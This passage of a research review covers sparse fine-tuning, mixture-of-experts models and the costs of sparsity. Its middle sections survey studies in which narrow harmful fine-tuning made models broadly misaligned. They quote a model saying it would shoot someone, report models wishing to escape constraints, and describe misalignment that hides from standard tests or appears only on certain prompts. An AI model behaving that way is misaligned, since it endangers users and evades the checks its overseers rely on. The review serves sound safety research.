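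To address the equal-learning objection, Lin and colleagues ran each method at many settings, varying learning rates, the size of the LoRA modules and the number of slots. The memory method gave better combinations of learning and retention throughout. They had used plain gradient descent for the memory method and a version of Adam for the others, so they also tested whether the optimizer explained the difference. When every method used Adam, the memory method still caused less forgetting for similar learning. With plain gradient descent, the other methods forgot less than they had with Adam but never learned the facts as well.

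The tests cover only the learning of facts, which may be unusually easy to isolate. One fact was the name of the cat in a British sitcom, and few other questions depend on it. Learning to reason or write code better probably requires changes to common features. The slots for those features would score low because so much ordinary text uses them. The algorithm would then have to either skip those slots and learn less, or update them and risk damaging other skills.

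### Attempts to repeat the result

A team at the University of Michigan has tried twice to add this method to an existing model, the small Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three of the model's neuron layers with memory layers. This made the model much worse at first, so they trained the new layers on general conversations to restore its abilities before teaching it new facts.

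The memory method learned the facts quickly with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned less and increased the loss on school mathematics. Full fine-tuning therefore did worse on both learning and forgetting, instead of showing the usual trade-off between them. It can learn trivia facts, as it did in the Meta experiments, so this baseline may have had poor settings or too little training. Goyal and colleagues also tried another formula for choosing slots, which preserved old skills better when the model learned from one set of questions but worse with another.

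In the second study, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions. This time they kept the original neurons and added the memory beside them. In one variant, training also adjusted how strongly the memory influenced the output.

| Method | Medical exam | Trivia | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
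|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Sparse memory, adjustable strength | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Sparse memory preserved the other abilities almost completely, but it gained only 2.5 points on the medical exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning. The researchers didn't test a weaker LoRA run with the same gain as sparse memory. If LoRA's losses grew in proportion to its gains, such a run would have lost about 3.4 points on trivia, far more than sparse memory's 0.4. But forgetting needn't be proportional, and the variant with adjustable strength, which gained 3.4 points on the exam and lost 3.3 on trivia, suggests that sparse memory's advantage shrinks as the model learns more.

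The initial training of the memory layers also complicates the comparison, since neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning had an equivalent stage. This training may be why perplexity fell slightly below the original model's. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate its effects from those of the sparse updates. When they replaced the original neurons, trivia accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points and perplexity rose by about 26%, so changing a finished model's architecture can cause more damage than the sparse updates prevent.

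### Is it the architecture or the freezing?

The methods with the least forgetting combine an architecture that has many rarely used parts with a rule that freezes most of the model. The architecture alone doesn't seem to be enough. When Lin and colleagues trained every weight of their memory model, its loss on school mathematics rose to 3.87, while sparse updates kept it below 1.5. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also lost general ability when all of its weights could change, despite its 66 experts per layer. These models might still have forgotten less than dense ones given the same training, but neither group fully fine-tuned a matched dense model for comparison.

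Freezing most of the weights isn't enough to prevent forgetting either. In the medical experiment, LoRA trained only about 9 million added weights. The sparse memory could change about 44 million values over the whole run, though only 1.4 million at any one step. LoRA still caused more forgetting, probably because its additions affect every token, while a memory slot affects only the tokens that retrieve it.

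The spillover formula predicts this pattern, since an update should matter most to inputs that use the weights it changes. The clearest evidence comes from a comparison within the Meta model that varied the choice of slots but kept the architecture and the number of trained slots the same. When the group chose slots only by how often the new batch used them, without comparing that use with ordinary web text, the model learned about as well but forgot more. Forgetting also increased when the group compared each batch with other trivia instead of web text, so that its choice of slots no longer avoided those used for other subjects.

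A dense model might benefit from the same rule. Many of its neurons are also nearly inactive on most text, so a developer could train only those that are highly active on the new data and seldom active on ordinary text. If this protected other skills as well as the memory layer does, while the model learned the new data equally well, developers wouldn't need a special architecture to confine an update. If it protected them less well, the likely reason would be that a dense model has too few neurons that are unimportant for other inputs.

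## Narrow harmful fine-tuning of mixture-of-experts models

Besides making a model forget, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model behaves badly in ways that the training data did not contain. Two small experiments found little of it in mixtures of experts with sparse routing, and some researchers suggest that such models resist it. Broader comparisons make that resistance doubtful, because the two open models that became misaligned most reliably were both mixtures of experts. These experiments test whether sparse models have fewer side effects, but none of them compared how many features the models' neurons hold, so they can't show whether reduced sharing made a difference.

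### Two encouraging experiments

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, fine-tuned three models on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of its 8 experts on each token, gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128. Models with sparser routing tended to become less misaligned, and the paper suggests sparsity as a way to contain misalignment.

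In January 2026, two participants in a London hackathon tested Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a model from NVIDIA. By their account, Qwen3-30B-A3B had given misaligned answers less than 1% of the time in the workshop study, even when training could change all its weights. Like Qwen3-30B-A3B, Nemotron has 128 experts per layer and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights on each token. Nemotron is a hybrid model. Mamba layers, which carry a compressed summary of the preceding text, replace much of the attention used in other models.

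The pair trained Nemotron in four ways, using either LoRA, with 883 million added weights, or full fine-tuning of all 31.8 billion weights, on 6,000 examples of either insecure or secure code. They saved 34 checkpoints in total, then asked each checkpoint and the original model 24 questions 50 times each, which produced 42,000 answers.

No checkpoint gave misaligned answers more than 0.6% of the time. With LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers peaked at 7 of 1,200 and fell to 1 by the end of training. The models trained on secure code also gave some harmful answers. The only pattern specific to insecure code appeared after full fine-tuning, when 9 of 10,800 answers expressed a wish to be free of constraints, eight of them in JSON.

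The pair's main explanation, which they call speculative, is that training on code mostly changes the experts that process code, not those that process conversation. They didn't measure which experts changed. They ran each condition only once and had no dense model for comparison. A language model scored the answers from only 9 of the 35 checkpoints, and the pair checked the rest with keyword searches and by hand. They also didn't report how well Nemotron learned to write insecure code. If it learned little, little harmful behavior could spread to other tasks.

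### Other differences between the models

Even if sparsity had no effect, three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The workshop result could also reflect the number of active weights, which would predict the same order. Mixtral uses about 13 billion weights per token, gpt-oss-20b about 3.6 billion and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 3.3 billion. The three models also come from different companies, and Mixtral is by far the oldest.

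Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison in *When Thinking Backfires*. They paired four mixture-of-experts models with dense models from the same developers, fine-tuned them all with LoRA on solutions to mathematics problems, and measured how often the models complied with 300 harmful requests. Such compliance is a different side effect from emergent misalignment, since the training data was harmless and the models had to be asked for something bad.

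The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, after training on either ordinary solutions to school problems or longer solutions that a language model had rewritten to include careless habits, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first guess.

| Family | Dense, ordinary solutions | Experts, ordinary solutions | Dense, careless solutions | Experts, careless solutions |
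|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8.70 | −0.05 | 22.17 | 21.07 |
| Phi-3.5 | 5.75 | 0.67 | 21.27 | 5.73 |
| Mistral | 11.28 | 14.18 | 7.66 | 36.00 |
| OLMo | 0.29 | −0.42 | 0.29 | 4.63 |

With ordinary solutions, the mixture of experts did better than the dense model in three of the four pairs. Yan and colleagues conclude from this result and two other mathematics datasets that mixtures of experts are less vulnerable. But with careless solutions, the mixtures of experts did worse in two pairs, and their average increase was about 17 points, compared with 13 for the dense models.

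Mixtral accounts for much of the bad result, and it has the least sparse routing of the four mixtures of experts, which would fit the workshop finding. However, its dense relative, Mistral-7B, was also the worst dense model after training on ordinary solutions, so Mixtral's poor results in the workshop study may be partly due to how its developer trained it. The pairs also aren't closely matched. Mixtral uses nearly twice as many weights per token as Mistral-7B, and has many more in total.

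### Twelve open models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models. They used LoRA to train each on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They repeated nearly all the open-model runs with a second random seed. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. When given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but that it would threaten the person with a gun and then shoot them after training on insecure code.

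The table shows how much lower the average score was after insecure code than after secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Routed experts active | Total weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 of 256 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 8 of 256 | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
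| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 8 of 128 | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 8 of 128 | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |

The other three models were dense, had at most 8 billion weights, and showed no significant difference.

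Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, but their results show that sparse routing is not enough to prevent emergent misalignment. Routing sparsity also doesn't predict the results well. DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b both run about 3% of their routed experts, yet DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest effect and gpt-oss-120b had none. The two versions of Qwen3-30B have the same architecture but different training, and only the base version became significantly misaligned, with one of its two seeds.

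These results don't show that a mixture-of-experts design makes the problem worse. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more affected, with a correlation of 0.67, and all the open models above 70 billion weights were mixtures of experts. A dense model as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 might have been affected even more.

The link with size is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein had to use an outside estimate for the size of GPT-4o, and they acknowledge that the correlation may depend on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. Small models can also become misaligned when the training data is bad advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a dense Qwen model with 3 billion weights on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts. All 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models became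 misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, though some of the test sentences were about safety and harm, which are topics close to the training data.

### Overtraining

The amount of training also matters. In the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint without a significant difference in alignment. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill with one seed and 100% with the other, and it became misaligned only later. For GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate reduced the difference in alignment from 2.38 to 0.56 points while preserving nearly all of the skill.

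A study that trains every model for the same number of steps could therefore measure one model before it becomes misaligned and another after. Stopping training early doesn't always help, however. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared much sooner, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

### The effect of the questions and the judge

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that replaces the usual handful of questions with 3,202 test items on eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It excludes items on the same subject as the training data. Two language models judge the answers, because earlier work had found that changing the judge or threshold could substantially change the misalignment rate for the same answers.

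For each behaviour, the score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

where *r* is how often the original model shows the behaviour and *r*′ is how often the fine-tuned model does. If a behaviour rises from 20% to 60% of answers, it has covered half of the distance to 100%, so the score is 0.5.

The group fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. Seven of the models are dense, and their average scores ranged from 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B to 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Because dense models alone can differ about sevenfold, someone comparing three models could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of sparsity.

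The choice of questions matters most for insecure code. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. Most of these models would have looked as safe as Nemotron on the standard questions. Results on those questions correlated strongly with the average over all eight behaviours (0.84), but the questions often missed deception, which rose in every model.

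The differences may also help explain conflicting results for gpt-oss-20b. Minegishi and colleagues found that it gave far more misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's test it scored slightly better after insecure code.

The eighth model in the benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed, with a score of 0.001. Like Nemotron, it is a hybrid with few attention layers. LoRA could change the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers and didn't touch the components that replace attention in the other 48. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have had less influence on this model as a result. This could also explain Nemotron's LoRA results, but not why full fine-tuning had so little effect on Nemotron.

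A low rate of misalignment can also mean that the model misbehaves only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with a system prompt telling them to be malicious. Training with such a prompt is known to reduce emergent misalignment on standard tests, but the models still misbehaved when given a harmless system prompt reminiscent of the coding task.

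Mixture-of-experts models might be especially prone to misalignment that appears only on certain prompts. If fine-tuning mainly changes the experts used for code, a model could answer ordinary questions normally but behave badly whenever a prompt activates those experts. Nemotron's nine strange wishes, nearly all in a code-like format, fit this idea, but there are too few of them to support it. To tell whether a model has avoided misalignment or is misaligned only on certain prompts, researchers would need to test it on prompts that resemble the training data.

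### A matched comparison

A better test would start with dense and sparse models that had the same pretraining data and chat training. Each sparse model would need two dense counterparts, one matching its total number of weights and one matching its number of active weights. Even then, the test couldn't completely isolate the effect of routing sparsity, because when experts make up most of a model, the share of experts that runs is roughly the number of active weights divided by the total, so changing that share means changing at least one of those numbers.

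One way to avoid this problem is to compare EMO, which Wang, Bhagia and Min trained with a pool of experts for each document, with its standard counterpart, which has the same size, training data and routing sparsity. EMO's experts are better separated by subject, so if separation protects a model, narrow harmful training should misalign EMO less than its counterpart. Both models would first need the same chat training, and the researcher would have to check that EMO's experts were still separate afterwards.

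The researcher would train each model on harmful data and on a harmless version of it, using several seeds, and save checkpoints often. They should compare checkpoints that have learned the harmful task equally well, because Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grows as the training error falls. In further runs, they could train only the experts, or only the attention layers and other shared parts. If training the shared parts alone caused just as much misalignment, separating the experts could offer little protection.

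To connect the result to feature sharing, the researcher would also need to estimate how many features each neuron represents. Otherwise, the router or the smaller number of active weights might explain why a sparse model was safer.

### Features that many subjects use

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that experts can prevent emergent misalignment. The misalignment may come from a feature that the model uses for many subjects. If so, giving unrelated features more room would not prevent it.

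Wang and colleagues looked for such features in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer, then measured which features became more active on their test questions after harmful fine-tuning. They selected 1,000 features whose activation had increased on average across nine misaligned models, and tested each one by adding its direction to the original model's activations. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment.

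The most effective feature represents what the group calls a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the harmful data. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The group also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. Unlike the fine-tuned models, it had no harmful examples to imitate and received only a score for each answer. It still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned a new persona, such as a "bad boy". The group suggests that this kind of misalignment is easy to learn because the model already has a representation of it.

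Vetter and colleagues found similar features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could produce misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The web pages that best matched these features often described villains and domination.

Harmful training also weakens useful features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that lost the most activity was connected with the model's normal role as an assistant. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. This feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which occurs in every conversation. Harmful training on one subject could therefore still weaken it, even in a model with separate experts for each subject.

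To find the parts of the network responsible, Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of their three versions of the small Qwen model by how strongly each head pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's output.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
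|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Swapping the outputs of the three shared heads between versions had roughly the same effect as using each version's own outputs, which suggests that the heads function similarly in every version. But this test used only nine prompts, and each kind of advice had only one training run.

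All tokens in a mixture of experts normally pass through the same attention heads. If these heads spread misalignment from one subject to another, they could still do so after experts are added. Nobody has yet repeated the head-replacement experiment on a mixture of experts.

### Overlap or a common feature?

The persona results are also consistent with the overlap account of Minegishi and colleagues. If the direction for insecure code partly overlaps with the direction for a toxic persona, researchers would see the same rise in the persona feature, and steering with that feature would have the same effects.

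The two accounts differ on whether the persona feature helps the model learn the harmful task. In the overlap account, it doesn't, and its rise is accidental. In the common-feature account, it does, because a character who gives bad advice about everything will also give bad advice about cars.

Some evidence favours a common feature. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* found that a model can learn harmful behaviour in one narrow area, but that becoming generally misaligned is a more stable and efficient way to fit the data. Nadaf's experiment supports this too, since blocking persona-like directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice.

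There is also evidence against a single feature behind all emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the directions along which misaligned models differed from normal behaviour. Models trained on advice or general chat had similar directions, but these had little in common with the directions from models trained on code. A model trained on bad medical advice became *more* misaligned when researchers removed the direction found in the version trained on insecure code. Haseeb and Tahir used three kinds of advice and no code, so the shared heads they found may belong to a mechanism specific to bad advice.

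Shared neurons may still play some part. When Yan and colleagues switched off the neurons most closely associated with refusing harmful requests, harmful compliance rose by 13 points, as expected, but accuracy in mathematics also fell by 18 points, compared with 7 points when they switched off random neurons. Refusal and mathematics therefore depend on some of the same neurons. The test doesn't show whether those neurons mix unrelated features or represent a single feature that both tasks need, such as one for checking a request carefully.

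A shared feature seems to explain misalignment that spreads from one kind of advice to another better than accidental overlap does. The case is weaker for insecure code, where overlap could contribute more. Separate experts could help mainly with misalignment caused by accidental overlap.

### When safety training stays local

Developers often want a model to generalize from its training examples, because they can't train it to refuse every possible harmful request. An architecture that confined the effects of harmful training to a few experts might also confine the effects of safety training.

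In GPT-4o, the effects of corrective training spread beyond the examples used. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and found that training it on 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely. Harmless data on an unrelated subject could also work. No one seems to have compared how far these effects spread in matched dense and sparse models.

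Sun, Huang and colleagues report in *MESA* that, in existing mixture-of-experts models, the ability to handle harmful requests safely is concentrated in a few experts. A model may then behave unsafely if the router doesn't choose those experts, and later fine-tuning could accidentally cause this by changing the router. Sun and colleagues propose spreading safety behaviour over more experts.

Safety training can also appear to work without correcting the experts that produce harmful answers. If the router learns to avoid those experts on the training examples, the model will pass similar tests, but the experts can still produce the same answers when the router sends them a different kind of request. *RASA* (2026) describes a method that trains those experts directly while keeping the routing stable. Compared with training all the weights, it made two mixture-of-experts models better at resisting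 unfamiliar attempts to get harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

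## What sparsity and modularity cost

The two main ways to build a sparser network are to make most of its weights zero and to use a mixture of experts. The first needs far more computation than a dense network of similar ability, while the second saves computation but needs much more memory. Most figures on such drawbacks don't test whether sparse or modular networks share fewer features, or whether training them causes fewer side effects. Research on superposition and loss is relevant to sharing, though. It suggests that networks overlap their features partly because this makes them more accurate.

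### Why sparse weights need so much computation

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model of comparable ability, for both training and use. Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

Part of the cause is that graphics processors (GPUs) do most of their arithmetic in circuits that multiply large solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, a common GPU for AI, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, almost every block contains a few of them, so the chip can skip almost none. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the chip does about 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. The slower general-purpose circuits can work on individual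 weights, and Gao and colleagues found them more efficient once fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

Some GPUs can also skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights. This can at most double the speed, and the OpenAI group generally gained less. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) combines the pattern with sparse activations to speed up pretraining, but the pattern allows half of the weights to be nonzero, far more than one in 1,000. Software support is also shrinking. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) cites the March 2026 change that removed routines for this pattern from vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

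Training also takes more computation and memory than the nonzero weights alone would require. Each layer needs three large matrix multiplications, which compute the layer's output, pass the error gradient back to the previous layer, and compute the gradient of the weights. The first two involve the sparse weights, so they could skip the zeros. The third multiplies activations by error gradients, and most of those numbers aren't zero. The algorithm uses only about one in 1,000 of the results, but it has to compute them all because it keeps whichever weights are largest after the update. The Adam optimizer also stores two running averages for every weight, including those at zero. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, the models trained noticeably worse.

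Many neurons also die, meaning they stop responding to any input, wasting width. To prevent this, the group kept at least four nonzero weights in each neuron, but this raised the loss and may have kept some useless neurons alive.

Several of these problems look solvable. The largest and sparsest models took 80% of their training to become sparse, but Gao and colleagues also found that a much faster schedule reached a similar loss. The hardware problem is harder to solve. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic. They therefore expect that networks with scattered zeros will never be as efficient as dense ones.

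### The trade-off between loss and circuit size

Weight sparsity also makes a model of a given size less accurate. When the OpenAI group held the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits for their 20 tasks shrank but the pretraining loss rose. Each model size has its own trade-off between circuit size and loss.

Wider models have a better trade-off between loss and circuit size. Adding neurons and channels while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives the model more ways to place those weights. Recording which weights are nonzero takes roughly *L* log *N* bits, where *L* is the number of nonzero weights and *N* is the total number of weights, so doubling *N* adds about one bit per nonzero weight. Each neuron also has fewer connections, which helps to explain why the circuits get smaller as the loss falls. But on ordinary hardware, computation grows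 with *N* because the hardware processes the zeros too.

More training data, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This may be because a better-trained model learns finer distinctions and has to fit them into the same connections.

Gao and colleagues could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes this as a challenge. By comparison, the smallest version of Gemma 3 has 270 million weights. Nobody yet knows whether sharing, which is low in small weight-sparse models, would stay low in one capable enough to be useful.

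### Cheaper ways to get sparse connections

In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid storing dense gradients and averages by training models that are sparse from the start. Every so often, the algorithm replaces the least important connections with the same number of new ones, chosen at random by default, so it doesn't need gradients for all the missing weights.

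New connections can disrupt training under Adam because they have no gradient history. With the usual settings, a connection added late in training takes a first step of about 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2 times the learning rate, however small its gradient. Established weights normally move by less than the learning rate. These large steps caused spikes in the loss, which the group prevented by restarting Adam's step count for each new connection and gradually raising that connection's learning rate. If a sparse model can replace connections during fine-tuning, the large steps might also disturb skills that share no features with the new task.

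In the group's experiments using this method with a 240-million-parameter model, one weight in four was nonzero, 250 times the share in OpenAI's sparsest models. A low loss at that level of sparsity doesn't show that the neurons hold fewer features.

Another approach starts from a finished dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix *W* with a product *AB* of two sparse matrices. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and briefly retrained the nonzero values, which gave a loss of 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 and needed about 140 times as many tokens, not counting the original training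 of GPT-2. About a third of the weights were still nonzero.

In a small test of side effects, the researchers edited one of GPT-2's original dense matrices to make "down" more likely than "left" after "The opposite of up is", and measured how much the predictions on seven unrelated prompts changed. For a similar improvement on the target, an edit guided by one of the sparse units changed the other predictions less than LoRA did. But an edit based directly on the model's activation for the target prompt, which used no sparse units, changed them even less. With one target and seven other prompts, the test is only weak evidence that sparse units help to localize changes, and it suggests that a developer may not need them.

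Developers can also make attention sparser in a finished model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to train OLMo-7B to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping its loss below a limit. The model kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose only from 2.25 to about 2.29. In the sparsified models, circuits for particular tasks used up to four times fewer attention heads. The method removes connections between tokens but leaves the weights inside each head dense, so it doesn't directly reduce how many features those weights serve.

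According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Drori's weight-sparse story models combine a sparse core with a dense output layer, which recovers some of the accuracy that fully sparse training loses. But every prediction passes through the dense layer, so fine-tuning would have to leave it frozen to prevent side effects there.

### Sparse activations cost less

Keeping most neurons inactive hurts performance much less than removing most connections. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used ReLU neurons and a mild penalty on activations. This left more than 99% of the neurons inactive on a typical token, with a negligible effect on benchmark scores. With new GPU routines, models with billions of parameters ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster.

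These gains are small for a network that leaves 99% of its neurons idle. One reason is that identifying the active neurons requires computing one of the three matrix products in each layer of neurons in full. If these layers account for 80% of the arithmetic, as they do in larger models, skipping idle neurons can at most roughly double the speed. The number of active neurons also varies widely between tokens, which makes the computation harder to organize.

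Wider layers can make up for the accuracy that a stricter limit on active neurons costs. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with different widths and limits on active neurons, and fitted the loss as

loss ≈ 1.696 × *M*<sup>−0.038</sup> × *K*<sup>−0.015</sup>

where *M* is the width of the neuron layers relative to the residual stream and *K* is the number of neurons active per token. By this formula, lowering *K* from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. However, in the widest model with *K* = 8, about 23% of the neurons were dead. The small models also all shared one random seed, so the formula may not hold for large ones.

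### Experts save computation but not memory

A mixture of experts avoids the hardware problem because its zeros come in large blocks. The GPU skips whole experts and runs the chosen ones as ordinary dense matrices. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3.3 billion weights and does about as much arithmetic as a dense model of that size.

The model still needs all its experts in memory, because the next token may use any of them. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 60 GB, while a dense model with 3.3 billion weights would need less than 7 GB. Even at one byte per weight, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 would not fit on eight 80 GB GPUs. When the experts are spread across GPUs, the GPUs have to send tokens to one another to reach the right experts.

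Sparser routing makes this imbalance worse. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with sparsity between 50% and 98%. For every budget of arithmetic operations, sparser models could reach a lower loss, and the best model had more total weights but used fewer of them per token. A developer who counts only arithmetic would choose a very sparse model, but one who also counts memory and communication might not.

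Fine-tuning needs extra memory because Adam stores two averages for every trainable weight. Freezing most of the experts avoids much of this. In some of the forgetting tests, freezing them also protected other skills, although the models sometimes learned less.

### How sparse can routing become?

A lower training loss doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 ran on each token. They trained each model on 125 billion tokens of text.

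As the group added experts without changing how many ran on each token, the training loss kept falling and scores on trivia and commonsense questions kept improving, but performance on school mathematics improved at first and then got worse. Among models that used the same number of weights per token, the sparsest were best at mathematics when that number was small, but less sparse ones were best when it was large. Models trained mainly on code showed the same pattern on programming tests.

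Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per weight, counting the weights in all the experts. For 125 billion tokens, that is about 6 billion weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that beyond this point, each expert is trained on too little text to learn to reason well, although the extra weights can still store facts. Running more experts per token also improved reasoning, even when the number of tokens per weight was the same.

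The group trained the models further with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and, separately, had each model answer every problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Both methods raised the scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer.

The best level of sparsity depends on the amount of data, so these results don't set a fixed limit on sparsity. With more text, a developer could add experts without reducing the number of tokens per weight. But a developer who added experts mainly to separate features would need more data as well as more memory. Keeping subjects apart, as EMO does, may also slightly lower a model's scores.

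Small datasets may be a particular problem for mixtures of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense models with mixtures of experts that used about as many weights per token, and found that the mixtures overfitted more when the training data was repeated. Fine-tuning often goes over a small dataset several times, so a mixture of experts might also memorize its new examples more readily than a dense model would. That could offset some of the protection that separate experts provide.

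### Superposition makes models more accurate

Reducing superposition also has a drawback that better hardware can't remove. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder. In their largest experiments, the network compressed 10,240 features, some much rarer than others, into far fewer dimensions.

*Weight decay*, which normally shrinks the weights a little at each training step, controlled the amount of superposition. With ordinary decay, the network stored only the most common features. With negative decay, which pushes every feature's direction towards length 1, it stored all the features in overlapping directions. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower losses.

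Extra width also helped the two kinds of network by different amounts. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1.2</sup>, the loss without superposition falls in proportion to 1/*m*<sup>0.2</sup>, where *m* is the number of dimensions. Nearly all of this loss comes from features that the network has dropped, and doubling the width reduces it by only 13%. With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between many directions in *m* dimensions is about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the loss. This halving held for many distributions of feature frequencies, unless common features were much more frequent than rare ones.

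The researchers then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and found that the vectors the output layer uses to score tokens overlapped about as much as the theory predicted. After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, the loss fell in proportion to 1/*m*<sup>0.91</sup>, close to the predicted 1/*m*.

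This is suggestive, but wider language models also have more weights and usually more layers, so something else could produce a similar exponent. Shi and colleagues point out that the measurements support a particular view of the output layer but don't show why loss falls across the whole network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model leaves out the transformer layers, which must also contribute to the loss. A stronger test would change the amount of superposition in otherwise identical language models and measure the loss.

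*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) later found that, in the same kind of toy network, the 1/*m* rule applies only above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. Below that width, the network represents only some of the features, and extra dimensions help less. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) extends the theory to how quickly a network learns. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers 152 combinations of language-model dimensions, notes that with a fixed number of parameters, a wider model must be shallower.

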